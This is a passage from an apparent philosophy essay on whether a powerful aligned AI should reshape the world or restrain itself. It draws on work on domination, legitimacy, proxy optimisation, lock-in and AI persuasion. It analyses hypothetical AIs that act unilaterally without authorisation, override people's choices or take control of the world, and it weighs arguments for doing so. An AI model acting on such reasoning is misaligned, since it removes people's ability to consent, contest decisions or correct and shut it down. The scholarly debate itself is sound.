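Limits have problems too. It's hard to believe that an AI should let a city burn down rather than enter one garage without permission. Nozick himself left open whether we may violate rights to prevent a moral catastrophe. If we may, an advocate of optimising the world can cite Bostrom's estimates of the lives lost by delay again, and argue that we are always facing a catastrophe. To resist this, we have to say that only grave harms can override rights, and that failing to create happy people isn't one. Someone who thinks a missed good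 is as bad as an equal harm will reject that, and on their view rights will hardly ever limit what the AI may do.

Another difficulty is that almost anything an AI does on a large scale has a small chance of violating someone's rights, so an AI that had to avoid every such risk could do almost nothing. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it is hard to see how they could do this without weighing it against the benefits.

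Tailcalled worries about a different problem with an AI that enforces boundaries between people. If people can get its help by reporting boundary violations, they will learn to describe whatever they want in those terms. Someone might also gain influence by making huge numbers of copies of the simplest being whose boundaries the AI respects. An AI that respects boundaries itself but doesn't enforce them between people would give people less reason to do these things.

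Respecting boundaries also doesn't guarantee a good future. Carlsmith accepts that people could obey the law and respect property in a world that had lost love, joy and even consciousness. He thinks these things will last only if agents who care about them have enough power to preserve them. That is a reason for an AI with good values to use its influence, but not to violate people's boundaries.

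### A kind master

Republicans, in the sense used in political philosophy, object to an AI having power over people, whatever it does with that power. Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary defender of this view, says that to be free is to have no master, even a generous one. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains this with Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

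Pettit calls this condition domination. By his definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if the person subject to it has no reliable control over it, even if it is neither random nor unkind.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to a superintelligent AI that is friendly to us. As Luck presents it, Sparrow argues that we should want to be free, that we are free only if nothing dominates us, and that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we should not want one to exist. Like a dictator, it would dominate us even if it interfered only for our own good. Sparrow doesn't think it would be enough for the AI to ask what we want and listen to the answer, because the ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and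 we could not overthrow a superintelligence. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye as equals. We couldn't do that with an agent so much more powerful than we are.

This argument counts against restraint as well as optimisation. An AI that could reorganise the world but leaves the paperclip makers alone still has power over them. If the AI is aligned, everyone else also depends on its operators' goodwill. A promise to hold back would not change this, but the operators could reduce the dependence by giving other people real power to overrule the AI or switch it off.

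Luck replies by applying Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good God would have at least as much power as a friendly superintelligence. We couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If the argument works, we should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects many people, including some who don't believe in God, to find this conclusion hard to accept, though a determined republican could accept it.

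Luck's other reply is more persuasive. He imagines that humanity grows rich and decadent with the help of a superintelligent AI, becomes afraid of losing its luxuries, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might build a rival AI. We go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless the AI can act against our interests, in which case it stops us. Luck thinks the future in which it stops us is better, even though the AI dominates us. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while something could still stop us for the right reasons.

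Luck finds support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's work on raising children. Parents have power over their children that the children can't control, and Gheaus argues that removing it entirely would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She thinks parents should aim for the least dominating arrangement that still provides these things. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He doesn't claim that adults are like children.

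Luck's story gives us much more reason to want an AI that could stop us from slaughtering our neighbours than one that is allowed to rearrange our lives. Luck thinks it would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but wrong to stop one from scolding a child a little too harshly. He isn't especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

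He also notes that, for Pettit, domination comes in degrees. So a republican who accepts that we need some protection from each other can still prefer an AI that can provide only that protection, because an AI with the power to change anything would dominate people in far more of their choices.

Republicans face Sen's paradox too. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004) argues that Pettit's idea of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberty and conflicts with the Pareto principle in a similar way. Some liberals avoid the conflict by assuming that people don't have preferences like Prude's and Lewd's. The paper argues that republicans can't easily do this, which makes sense because they want freedom to be secure even when other people would like to meddle. So a republican may have to accept some outcomes that everybody likes less than an available alternative.

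### Correct decisions that nobody authorised

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, criticise building AI systems as if other people were just part of the environment, to be predicted and worked around. One of their main complaints is that these predictions fail because people change their behaviour in response to the AI. But they argue that even a superintelligence that could foresee every reaction shouldn't act unilaterally, because its decisions would lack legitimacy.

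In an open society, people affected by an important decision can contribute information that only they have, ask for reasons and challenge the result. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an AI bypasses this process when it imposes an outcome, and that the outcome therefore lacks legitimacy even if it is technically correct. They treat legitimacy as a side constraint on decisions, in Nozick's terms. It limits which solutions are admissible, and they say we should not weigh it against efficiency.

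Suppose a town needs a hospital, and the best site has a full warehouse on it. In one version, the council holds a hearing, the owners object and lose their appeal, and the council compensates them and clears the site. In the other, an AI predicts this outcome, empties the warehouse overnight, and pays the owners the same amount. The town gets the same hospital either way, but in the second version nobody has to give the owners a reason or listen to their answer, and the owners have no chance to win their case.

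Trivedi and colleagues also argue that people in open societies persistently and reasonably disagree about values. Any objective function favours some values over others, so an AI that maximises one settles questions that a democracy deliberately leaves open. An advocate of optimisation can reply that if the AI's values are correct, it knows the answers to these questions. But that wouldn't entitle it to settle them for everyone, just as the truth of one religion wouldn't entitle its followers to settle religious questions for everyone else.

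Nor can we always rely on people being happy with the result afterwards, because AI systems can change what people want, as Trivedi and colleagues point out. They cite evidence that YouTube users move from milder to more extreme videos, and that the site's recommendations can make such videos easier to reach. An AI could solve the problem of Prude and Lewd by changing Prude's preferences until he wanted to read the book more than anything else. The cycle would disappear, and both men would get their first choice. But Prude's approval would be poor evidence that the AI had treated him properly, because the AI would have produced that approval itself.

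Part of the case for legitimacy is practical. Markets and legal systems work only while people accept them, and people who stop accepting an arrangement will resist it, evade it or withdraw. This is a good reason for caution with any AI that depends on human cooperation, but a weaker one with an AI that has something close to control in depth, because it could carry on without our cooperation.

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that many interacting systems can collude, deadlock or race to the bottom, so one well-aligned optimiser might be safer. They reply that this optimiser would also have to act among people and institutions that respond to it, and that there would be no backup if its alignment were slightly wrong. This is a strong argument against building one, but it doesn't answer the thought experiment, which assumes that the AI's values are right and that it can carry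 them out reliably.

A more serious problem is that proper procedures can produce terrible results. Legislatures and courts upheld slavery for generations. If legitimacy is an absolute limit, an AI in such a society would have had to wait for those institutions to abolish it. Allowing the AI to intervene against sufficiently grave wrongs would mean weighing legitimacy against other considerations.

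Defenders of legitimacy can reply that those procedures were never legitimate for the people they enslaved, who had no vote and often no right to be heard in court. An AI that freed them would not be overriding a fair process in which they had taken part. This argument would allow an AI to intervene on behalf of people whom a society shuts out of its decisions, but not to clear the garages of paperclip makers who vote, pay their taxes and have refused to let it.

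An ambitious AI could also satisfy the legitimacy argument. If the paperclip makers and everyone else affected had, through a process they accepted, authorised it to improve their town, and could later withdraw that authority, it would not be acting unilaterally even if it rebuilt the whole town.

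## What if the values are mistaken or incomplete?

So far we have assumed that the AI's values are correct. But operators might leave something important out of their values or give it the wrong weight, and an AI aligned with them would then reproduce the mistake everywhere. A person with slightly mistaken values usually does little damage, but a global optimiser with the same values could do far more because it pursues them much harder.

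### Why effort makes errors worse

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that wants good research and measures it by counting publications. At first, aiming for more publications also produces more good research. But the department's time is limited, and eventually its members publish many variations on the same paper, which raises the count while the research gets worse.

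In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith describes a more extreme version of this problem. Suppose an AI's utility function is slightly wrong but closely matches the true one on the options people normally face. A powerful AI searches a much larger set of options, including very strange ones, where the two functions may no longer match. If they are completely uncorrelated there, the option that scores highest on the wrong function will on average be no better than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a proof, and we would still need to explain when and why the two functions disagree.

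### Leaving out one good

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives one possible answer, using a model in which people care about *L* attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI's objective includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and the AI keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible.

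Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the AI could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase something in its objective, so the world wouldn't have settled yet.

This result might not be bad overall, because the gains could outweigh the losses. The second theorem says when the outcome will be as bad as you like. Choose any level of value, however low. The true value of the world will eventually fall to that level or below if two conditions hold:

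- **No direction stays good for ever:** The set of states that are affordable and worth at least a given amount must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if we keep pushing the world in any one direction, it eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- **A low enough floor:** At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, described the theorem as meaning roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of possible states is arbitrarily bad.

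The effect of leaving out a value depends heavily on how goods combine, as a small example shows. Suppose we have 100 units to spend on four equally important goods, none of which can fall below zero. We would spend 25 on each. An AI whose objective omits the fourth good spends about 33.3 on each of the other three and nothing on the fourth.

| How the goods combine | 25 of each | Fourth good omitted | Loss |
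|---|---|---|---|
| Add the amounts | 100 | 100 | None |
| Add the square roots | 20 | About 17.3 | About 13% |
| Multiply the amounts | 390,625 | 0 | Everything |

Adding square roots gives each good diminishing returns, so the first few units are worth more than later ones, while multiplying makes each good worthless without the others.

Whether the flawed AI is better than no AI depends on how we combine the values of the goods. Suppose today's world wastes most of its budget and has only 10 units of each good. If we add the square roots of the amounts, today's world is worth about 12.6, and the AI raises this to 17.3 even though it eliminates one of the goods. If we multiply the amounts, today's world is worth 10,000, and the AI reduces this to zero.

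The total also falls as the floor gets lower. Suppose the fourth good can fall to −300, as when a factory runs up an environmental debt, and every unit below zero subtracts one unit of value. The AI now has 400 units to spend on the other three goods. Their square roots add up to about 34.6, but the debt subtracts 300, so the total is about −265. The second theorem describes this kind of case.

Neth points out that the theorem doesn't establish how high the floors are, and a high floor may save us. The compactness condition also rules out any utility function that puts a limit on how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible world in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today's. By the first theorem, an AI that settles on a world maximising an objective without that attribute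 will then leave us worse off than we are now. Our example meets this condition when the goods multiply. When we add square roots with a floor of zero, it does so only if today's world is already worth more than 17.3.

Real values probably include goods of both kinds. The future would be somewhat worse without opera, but it might have no value at all without consciousness. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be a product of many factors, in which case many goods are like consciousness. Operators can forget some of what people care about and still get a good future, but not if they forget a good on which the value of everything else depends, and nobody has a complete list of those goods.

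### Other people's values

This argument about small errors applies to any agent with slightly different values and enough power, so Carlsmith asks whether it applies to other humans. Yudkowsky has argued that losing just one of our values could make the future worthless. Without boredom, he says, we might replay a single perfect experience forever, and if we didn't value contact with reality, we might spend our lives in machines that simulate pleasant experiences. But some of Carlsmith's friends think such futures would be fine. If they still thought so after careful reflection, then on Yudkowsky's view, giving one of them control of the universe would be about as bad as giving it to an AI that makes paperclips.

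People who agree about almost everything today might want opposite things if they had unlimited power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want to reduce suffering. Both have reason to support hospitals, but Carlsmith suggests that with enough power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would leave it empty. Even classical utilitarians might split over slightly different ideas of pleasure. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that you shouldn't trust anyone else, or even your future self, since a book or a love affair might change your values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He expects that a great many people would create a much better world than a paperclip-maximising AI would.

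Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to expect at least some divergence. People with different values agree about health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the first might want people to live in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which the second could consider a poor life. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres must still be close, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

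The main reply is that human values overlap, and that people can often settle the remaining conflicts by trading. In the comments on Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), one commenter points out that human brains are very similar and that people have already converged a lot on moral questions, even though modern life is far from the conditions in which we evolved. The commenter expects more agreement about whether slavery is wrong than about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. But people who disagree about ice cream can eat different flavours, and in a large universe they could live very different lives.

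A commenter in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, imagines a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether anyone else starves. Any one of them would be a terrible dictator for the rest. Yet they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone, because each person needs only to be included, not to be in control. Another commenter adds that one person may want another to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. Optimising the first person's values would then also help the second, even if their tastes have nothing in common.

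These replies work better for preferences about our own lives than for preferences about the whole universe. Someone who thinks there should be no suffering anywhere won't be satisfied with a planet of her own where nobody suffers. Trade also requires each side to have something to offer, and the operators of an all-powerful AI might need nothing from anyone else. Carlsmith suggests that the problem is therefore partly about the balance of power. We can now live with people whose values we distrust because none of them can remake the universe.

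### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can avoid the damage by watching what the AI does and regularly giving it a new objective, made up of the attributes that would currently add the most value for the resources they use. This reliably improves the world, up to a point, as long as the AI doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can react. If the AI also leaves every attribute outside its current objective untouched, a version of this method eventually reaches the best possible state.

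Neth doubts that we could do this, because we would have to know how much every attribute matters, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need a simplified objective. He considers the more modest plan of letting the AI run until things start getting worse and then switching it off. Even this might be difficult, because the harm may be delayed, or hard to distinguish from harm with other causes.

Both plans work only if people can change the AI's objective or stop it. They fail under lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change a set of values or institutions.

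Soares thinks it would be an enormous tragedy if any modern society locked in its current values. He asks us to imagine that the Romans had done so two thousand years ago. Slavery and public fights to the death might now be permanent, and the people responsible would have sincerely believed they were preserving a good society. We probably have serious moral mistakes of our own and, like the Romans, we can't list them in advance.

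But we can't assume that moral views get better over time. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that our values come from the same history we are judging, so we naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and people might be equally pleased with them. Someone who expects values to drift at random has a reason to lock in today's values before they are lost. But a Roman could have used the same argument to preserve slavery, so its strength depends on how confident we are that our values are already right.

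Moorhouse and MacAskill also observe that much past progress came from mistreated groups who protested on their own behalf. Chickens can't do this, and people might design digital minds that never complain. So even if our values have improved, we may still be missing wrongs whose victims can't protest.

In the past, rulers died and their successors changed things, which limited how long a ruler's values lasted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks) would remove this limit. They think it would be technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values without error, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would apply to bad values as well as good ones.

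In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists several developments that could make today's choices last, including institutions enforced by AI, a worldwide concentration of power, the settlement of space, people who never die, and people who can permanently alter their own minds. He isn't very confident that these will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

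Several items on this list could happen without a global optimiser. Immortal rulers could preserve their values while an aligned AI did nothing. So restraint by one AI avoids one route to lock-in but leaves others open. An advocate of optimisation might therefore want the AI to stop anyone, including its own operators, from locking in their values. Soares argues for something like this. He thinks a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe, but should then leave the long-term future to a process that allows moral views to develop.

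### Goods without a common scale

Even a complete list of goods might not be enough. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap*, from Berlin's value pluralism, that no utility function could represent human values completely. Suppose world A has more liberty, world B has more equality, and neither is better. Adding one pleasant park to A would improve it slightly, but it is hard to believe that this would make A better than B. A utility function, however, gives each world a number. If A and B had different numbers, one would already be better, and if they had the same number, any improvement to A would make it better than B.

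A common reply is to use a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of worlds and leaves others unranked. For instance, the AI could score each good separately and count one world as better than another only if it scores at least as well on every good and better on at least one. It would rule out any world that is worse than another by this test and keep the rest. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but says it only postpones the problem, because the AI still has to act. It can use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person each time, and he thinks people couldn't keep up with all the decisions.

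But people also have to choose between goods they can't compare. Someone who becomes a nurse instead of a violinist needn't think nursing is better, and we wouldn't normally call her choice a mistake. An AI that picks one of several unranked worlds hasn't made a mistake either.

When a global optimiser chooses between two goods, it chooses for everyone, so the world may lose one of them entirely, and the optimiser can't justify the loss by saying that its choice was better. If a million people choose for themselves between nursing and music, the world will have both nurses and violinists. So if Berlin was right, we have a reason to let different people choose differently, even if an AI could use a partial ordering without contradiction.

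We could instead tell the AI to change the world only when the result would be better in some respect and worse in none. But almost any large reorganisation makes something worse, so even an AI built to optimise the world would mostly hold back under this rule.

Leaving a good out of an AI's objective is still dangerous if goods have no common scale. Neth's Actual Balance condition requires only an ordering of worlds, and that ordering can leave some pairs of worlds unranked. If every world without consciousness is worse than ours, an AI that maximises an objective that omits consciousness will make things worse, whether or not we can compare liberty with equality.

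### Two conclusions from the same premise

If value is fragile, so that small errors in an AI's values become disastrous under extreme optimisation, we might conclude either that an AI must have almost exactly the right values before it optimises the world, or that nothing should optimise the world so hard. These conclusions differ on whether extreme optimisation is avoidable. In Yudkowsky's usual picture, as Carlsmith describes it, some agent will end up optimising the universe hard for its own goals unless civilisation collapses or people coordinate very actively. If that is true, an aligned AI that holds back leaves another agent to decide what the universe is optimised for.

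We again count extinction as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. Suppose careful optimisation has a probability *p* of achieving the best feasible future and otherwise produces a future worth 0, while restraint leads to a future worth *r*. If we care only about expected value, we should optimise when *p* is greater than *r*. When value is fragile, *p* is small because the AI will probably miss the target, but *r* may also be small because people without an optimiser will probably miss it too. So we can't tell from fragility alone which is larger.

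If *r* is 0.03 and *p* is 0.05, optimising looks slightly better. But if a failed attempt would produce a future worth −0.1, *p* would have to be above about 0.12 for optimising to be better. If waiting a century would let people raise their chance of success from 5% to 20%, they should wait, as long as they could still act at the end of it. By Bostrom's estimates, a century's delay would waste almost nothing compared with what is at stake. But if there were a 90% chance that someone else would seize control and ruin the future in the meantime, waiting would be worth only 0.02, and optimising now would be better.

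Someone who thinks value is fragile should favour holding back if restraint can last and people can use the time to find and correct their mistakes. They have a reason to favour optimising now if they expect a worse agent to act first. There may be options in between, such as AI designs that penalise large impacts, or "quantilizers", which choose at random from a set of good actions instead of always taking the best.

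If value isn't fragile, the argument from error is much weaker. In the square-root example, the AI improved a wasteful world despite leaving out a quarter of what mattered. Someone who thinks real values are like that can still object to global optimisation, but mainly because nobody agreed to it.

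## Where does shaping the future end and imposing on it begin?

People influence each other all the time without anyone's authorisation. Parents teach, writers persuade, and legislatures pass laws that will bind people who have not been born. A powerful AI that respected everyone's boundaries would still influence people in ways like these, so we need a way to distinguish such influence from the interference we have been objecting to. As a first attempt, an AI imposes on people if it fixes outcomes for them in a way they have not accepted and cannot undo. It shapes the future if it influences what happens later but leaves the people affected able to refuse, revise or reverse that influence.

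### What to do with unlimited power

In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson accused his co-blogger Yudkowsky of trying to take over the world. Yudkowsky responded by asking what someone who was handed unlimited power could do with it that wouldn't amount to taking over.

He made the imaginary power perfectly precise and free of side effects, which removes most of the usual excuses for not helping people. An ordinary government might say that a law protecting everyone's rights must also protect the right of Fred, who is deranged, to give himself electric shocks all day. Someone with unlimited power could protect everyone's rights except Fred's, so their only excuse for not helping him would be that they shouldn't.

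Hanson first imagined a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. He would take the ring if he thought someone else was about to grab it and would use it worse, and he accepted that the others might see this as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that he had asked about using the ring, not taking it. Hanson then said he would make no sudden moves, think very carefully and ask for advice. He didn't want to plan further because he thought the situation was unlikely and his effort was better spent on likelier ones.

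One reader objected that about 100 people die every minute, so more than 50 million would die during a year of careful thought. Yudkowsky had once avoided the question by planning to let a superintelligence answer it, but he came to find this suspicious. He argued that it is odd to be confident you can build a machine that will answer a question well if you have no idea how to answer it yourself.

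Another reader thought that any use of the power would look like a takeover to somebody. If you give each person whatever they want, you destroy the traditional and collective ways of life that other people value. If you bring about one utopia, everyone who wanted a different one will hate you, and if you do very little, those who wanted more help will hate you too. So we can't require an AI to act only in ways that nobody minds.

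*So you've taken over the world* gives more specific advice, in the same cautious spirit as Hanson's. It recommends making some other people so secure that you couldn't destroy them even if you became angry with them, partly because they could then tell you things you don't want to hear. Following this advice would mean giving up unlimited power. The paper also recommends finding ways to get AI advice you have reason to trust, and considering whether to develop more advanced AI slowly.

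### Doing nothing

Yudkowsky also considered doing nothing. He drew on an argument, which he credited to Epicurus, that a god who could prevent evil but chose not to would be malevolent. Similarly, someone who could cure every disease and didn't would seem to have decided that sick people should stay sick.

But he didn't think holding back was always wrong. He thought people who don't trust themselves not to destroy the world would be right to leave it alone, and that murderers would still be responsible for their own murders. He also thought it would stretch the ordinary meaning of "taking over the world" to say that such a person had done it. His objection was only that there are better things to do with unlimited power.

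This is a problem for our definition of imposing. People with cancer haven't accepted their illness and can't undo it. If an AI imposes that outcome on them by declining to cure them, then it imposes on people whatever it does, and the distinction between shaping and imposing is useless.

We can avoid this by comparing people's options with those they would have had if the AI had never existed. An AI that withholds a cure leaves patients with the same options they would have had without the AI. It may be doing something terribly wrong, like a passer-by who lets a child drown, but it is failing to rescue the patients rather than imposing on them.

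This comparison gives a different result once people depend on the AI. Suppose an AI has run a country's hospitals for thirty years, and nobody there has trained as a surgeon in that time. If its operators stop it, patients will be worse off than if it had never existed. The operators will have taken away something people had reason to rely on, even if they call this restraint.

### Choosing what later people will value

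Hanson has also complained that people worried about AI want too much control over the values of those who come after us. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, these people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to attack us or to have worthless goals. Hanson expects AIs to think roughly as we do, because people will design them to fit into human jobs and institutions, and he expects laws to constrain them as they constrain us. He also expects our descendants to become very different from us even without AI. He thinks human values have already changed enormously, mainly through competition, chance and new technology rather than careful reflection. He therefore sees the special fear of AIs as prejudice against outsiders.

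Carlsmith doubts that AIs will be so similar to us, or that our laws will protect us if AIs have most of the hard power. He takes the point about our descendants more seriously but draws a different conclusion. If their values will drift until they build a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection, he thinks we have a reason to want more control over the future.

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad not to have been replaced by someone with different values. If we accidentally created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should instead ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps he could have come to see that he was wrong.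 If so, preserving slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he doesn't think reflection explains much of the change in values since then.

Even so, Carlsmith admits some discomfort with controlling what later people value. C. S. Lewis described a similar worry in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis imagined a generation that learns to give its descendants whatever character it likes. The few people in charge, whom he called the "conditioners", would decide what everyone after them valued. Lewis thought this so-called conquest of nature would be the rule of a few hundred people over billions. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how those machines would be used.

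Lewis contrasted this with ordinary teaching. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son so, is passing on a standard he accepts himself. Lewis compared him to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father doesn't believe it but finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis concluded that rulers can avoid tyranny only if they believe in an objective morality that binds them as well as the people they rule.

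In *On the abolition of man* (2024), Carlsmith distinguishes between changing a person and choosing which person will exist. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. You haven't brainwashed Alice, because she never existed. Carlsmith credits the philosopher Derek Parfit with the insight that our influence on future generations is nearly always of the second kind.

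He also denies that choosing Bob's values makes Bob a slave. Suppose you give Bob a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, knowing that he will choose joy. Bob can still think about the choice for as long as he likes, and nobody is threatening him. If you found out that a powerful being had created you because it liked the values you would end up with, you would be as free to leave your job as you were the day before.

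Carlsmith thinks the way we influence people matters whether or not morality is objective. Even if some values were objectively true, it would be wrong to pin everyone down and rewire their brains to accept them.

These are good replies to the claim that anyone who shapes later people's values enslaves them, but they are less reassuring about an AI that designs a whole civilisation. Bob's happiness to exist doesn't show that we chose well, because the members of the civilisation devoted to suffering are happy to exist too. Carlsmith himself gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, deeply loyal to his regime. Each copy is as free as Bob. But the dictator has made sure that nobody will ever want to replace the regime, and this seems tyrannical even though he hasn't brainwashed anyone.

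Carlsmith adds that the distinction between Alice and Bob may not help the people who train AI systems. They repeatedly adjust a system that already exists, and at some point it might have values of its own and not want them changed. If such systems matter morally, training could be more like brainwashing Alice than creating Bob.

Chance, natural selection and other people's choices would determine later values if we tried to avoid the problem by having no influence on them. Carlsmith thinks leaving things to these forces is often wise, but he doesn't think they are better in principle than deliberate influence.

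### Consent and the chance to revise

Carlsmith doesn't claim to have a complete account of acceptable influence. He suggests that it matters whether people consent, whether they understand what they are getting into, whether they are free to refuse, and how the influence works. We can also ask whether people can revise the result, how much it leaves open, and whether they keep the power to resist. To test these criteria, we can apply them to five cases:

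- Parents teach their daughter to share and to keep promises.
- An assembly writes a constitution.
- Soldiers are about to massacre a village, and an AI disables their weapons.
- An AI talks privately with millions of voters to win support for a policy.
- An AI sets property rules for galaxies that nobody has reached yet.

| | Consent | Revision | Works through reasons | Left open | Power to resist |
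|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Child** | Not at first | Yes, when she is older | Increasingly | Most of her life | Grows with age |
| **Constitution** | From voters, but not later generations | Yes, if amendable | During the debate | Most political decisions | Through courts and elections |
| **Massacre** | From villagers, but not soldiers | Soldiers lose their chance to kill | No | Everything except the killing | Soldiers lose it |
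| **Persuasion** | To the conversation, at most | Opinions can change back | Only partly | Depends on the policy | Yes, if people recognise it |
| **Empty space** | Not from later settlers | Harder once people settle | No | How owners use their share | Depends on who enforces the rules |

An AI isn't imposing on adults if they understand what it is offering, are free to refuse, and agree. But we can't require everyone's consent. The soldiers would refuse to let the AI disable their weapons, and their refusal hardly matters. Later generations can't vote on a constitution. A small child can't consent to her upbringing, and we can't always go by what she would approve of if she thought about it. Carlsmith suspects that very young children don't yet have settled values to consult.

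When judging whether an influence is reversible, it is more useful to ask whether people can change things from now on than whether they can restore the past. Nobody can give the daughter a different childhood, but when she is older she can decide that her parents were wrong about sharing.

By this standard, some permanent rules are acceptable. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon its basic protection of human dignity. This limits later voters, but it also helps prevent a temporary majority from silencing everyone else for good. Property rules for empty space are more worrying. They are easy to change while the galaxies are empty, but once people have built their lives around the rules, any change will take something from somebody.

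### What counts as giving reasons

It seems better to change people's minds by giving them reasons than by drugging them. Carlsmith says he is generally happy for others to try to win him over with thought experiments, but not for them to adjust his brain directly. By this standard, it seems acceptable for an AI to persuade people by talking to them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI systems can be, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

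The AI systems changed people's ratings by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did. They also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

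The AI also outperformed professional canvassers, by 5.9 points on political attitudes. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could produce. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took around a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

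So an AI can offer people arguments and evidence without persuading them by the quality of its reasons. If its messages would have worked just as well with false claims in them, people's agreement is weak evidence that they have seen something true. However, the number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive, so human persuaders have the same fault. The research doesn't show why more claims help. Long messages may look impressive, or they may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds relevant, which would be a more respectable way to change someone's mind.

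Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared as well. This makes a single conversation look much more like shaping than imposing, although nobody yet knows what happens if people have such conversations every week. But a change of opinion that lasts only a month can decide a referendum, and the result might last for decades.

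Whether an AI gives reasons is a useful criterion when it is trying to change someone's mind, but it is less useful in the other cases. The AI that stops the massacre doesn't persuade anybody, and property rules bind even people who think the arguments for them are bad.

### Changing the rules instead of the results

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) considers how a powerful AI could help people without running their lives. Suppose an AI's goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, and it predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you the missing $250. Your work made no difference to the result, even though you seem to have earned nearly all of the money, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing.

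Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do. The second AI is far more generous, but it leaves you more in control:

| What you would earn yourself | Total if the AI tops you up | Total if the AI gives everyone $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If you would earn *w* by yourself, the AI that tops you up makes your total the larger of *w* and $1,000,000, so what you earn doesn't change your total unless it exceeds a million. With the flat gift, your total is *w* + $1,000,000, so every dollar you earn adds to it.

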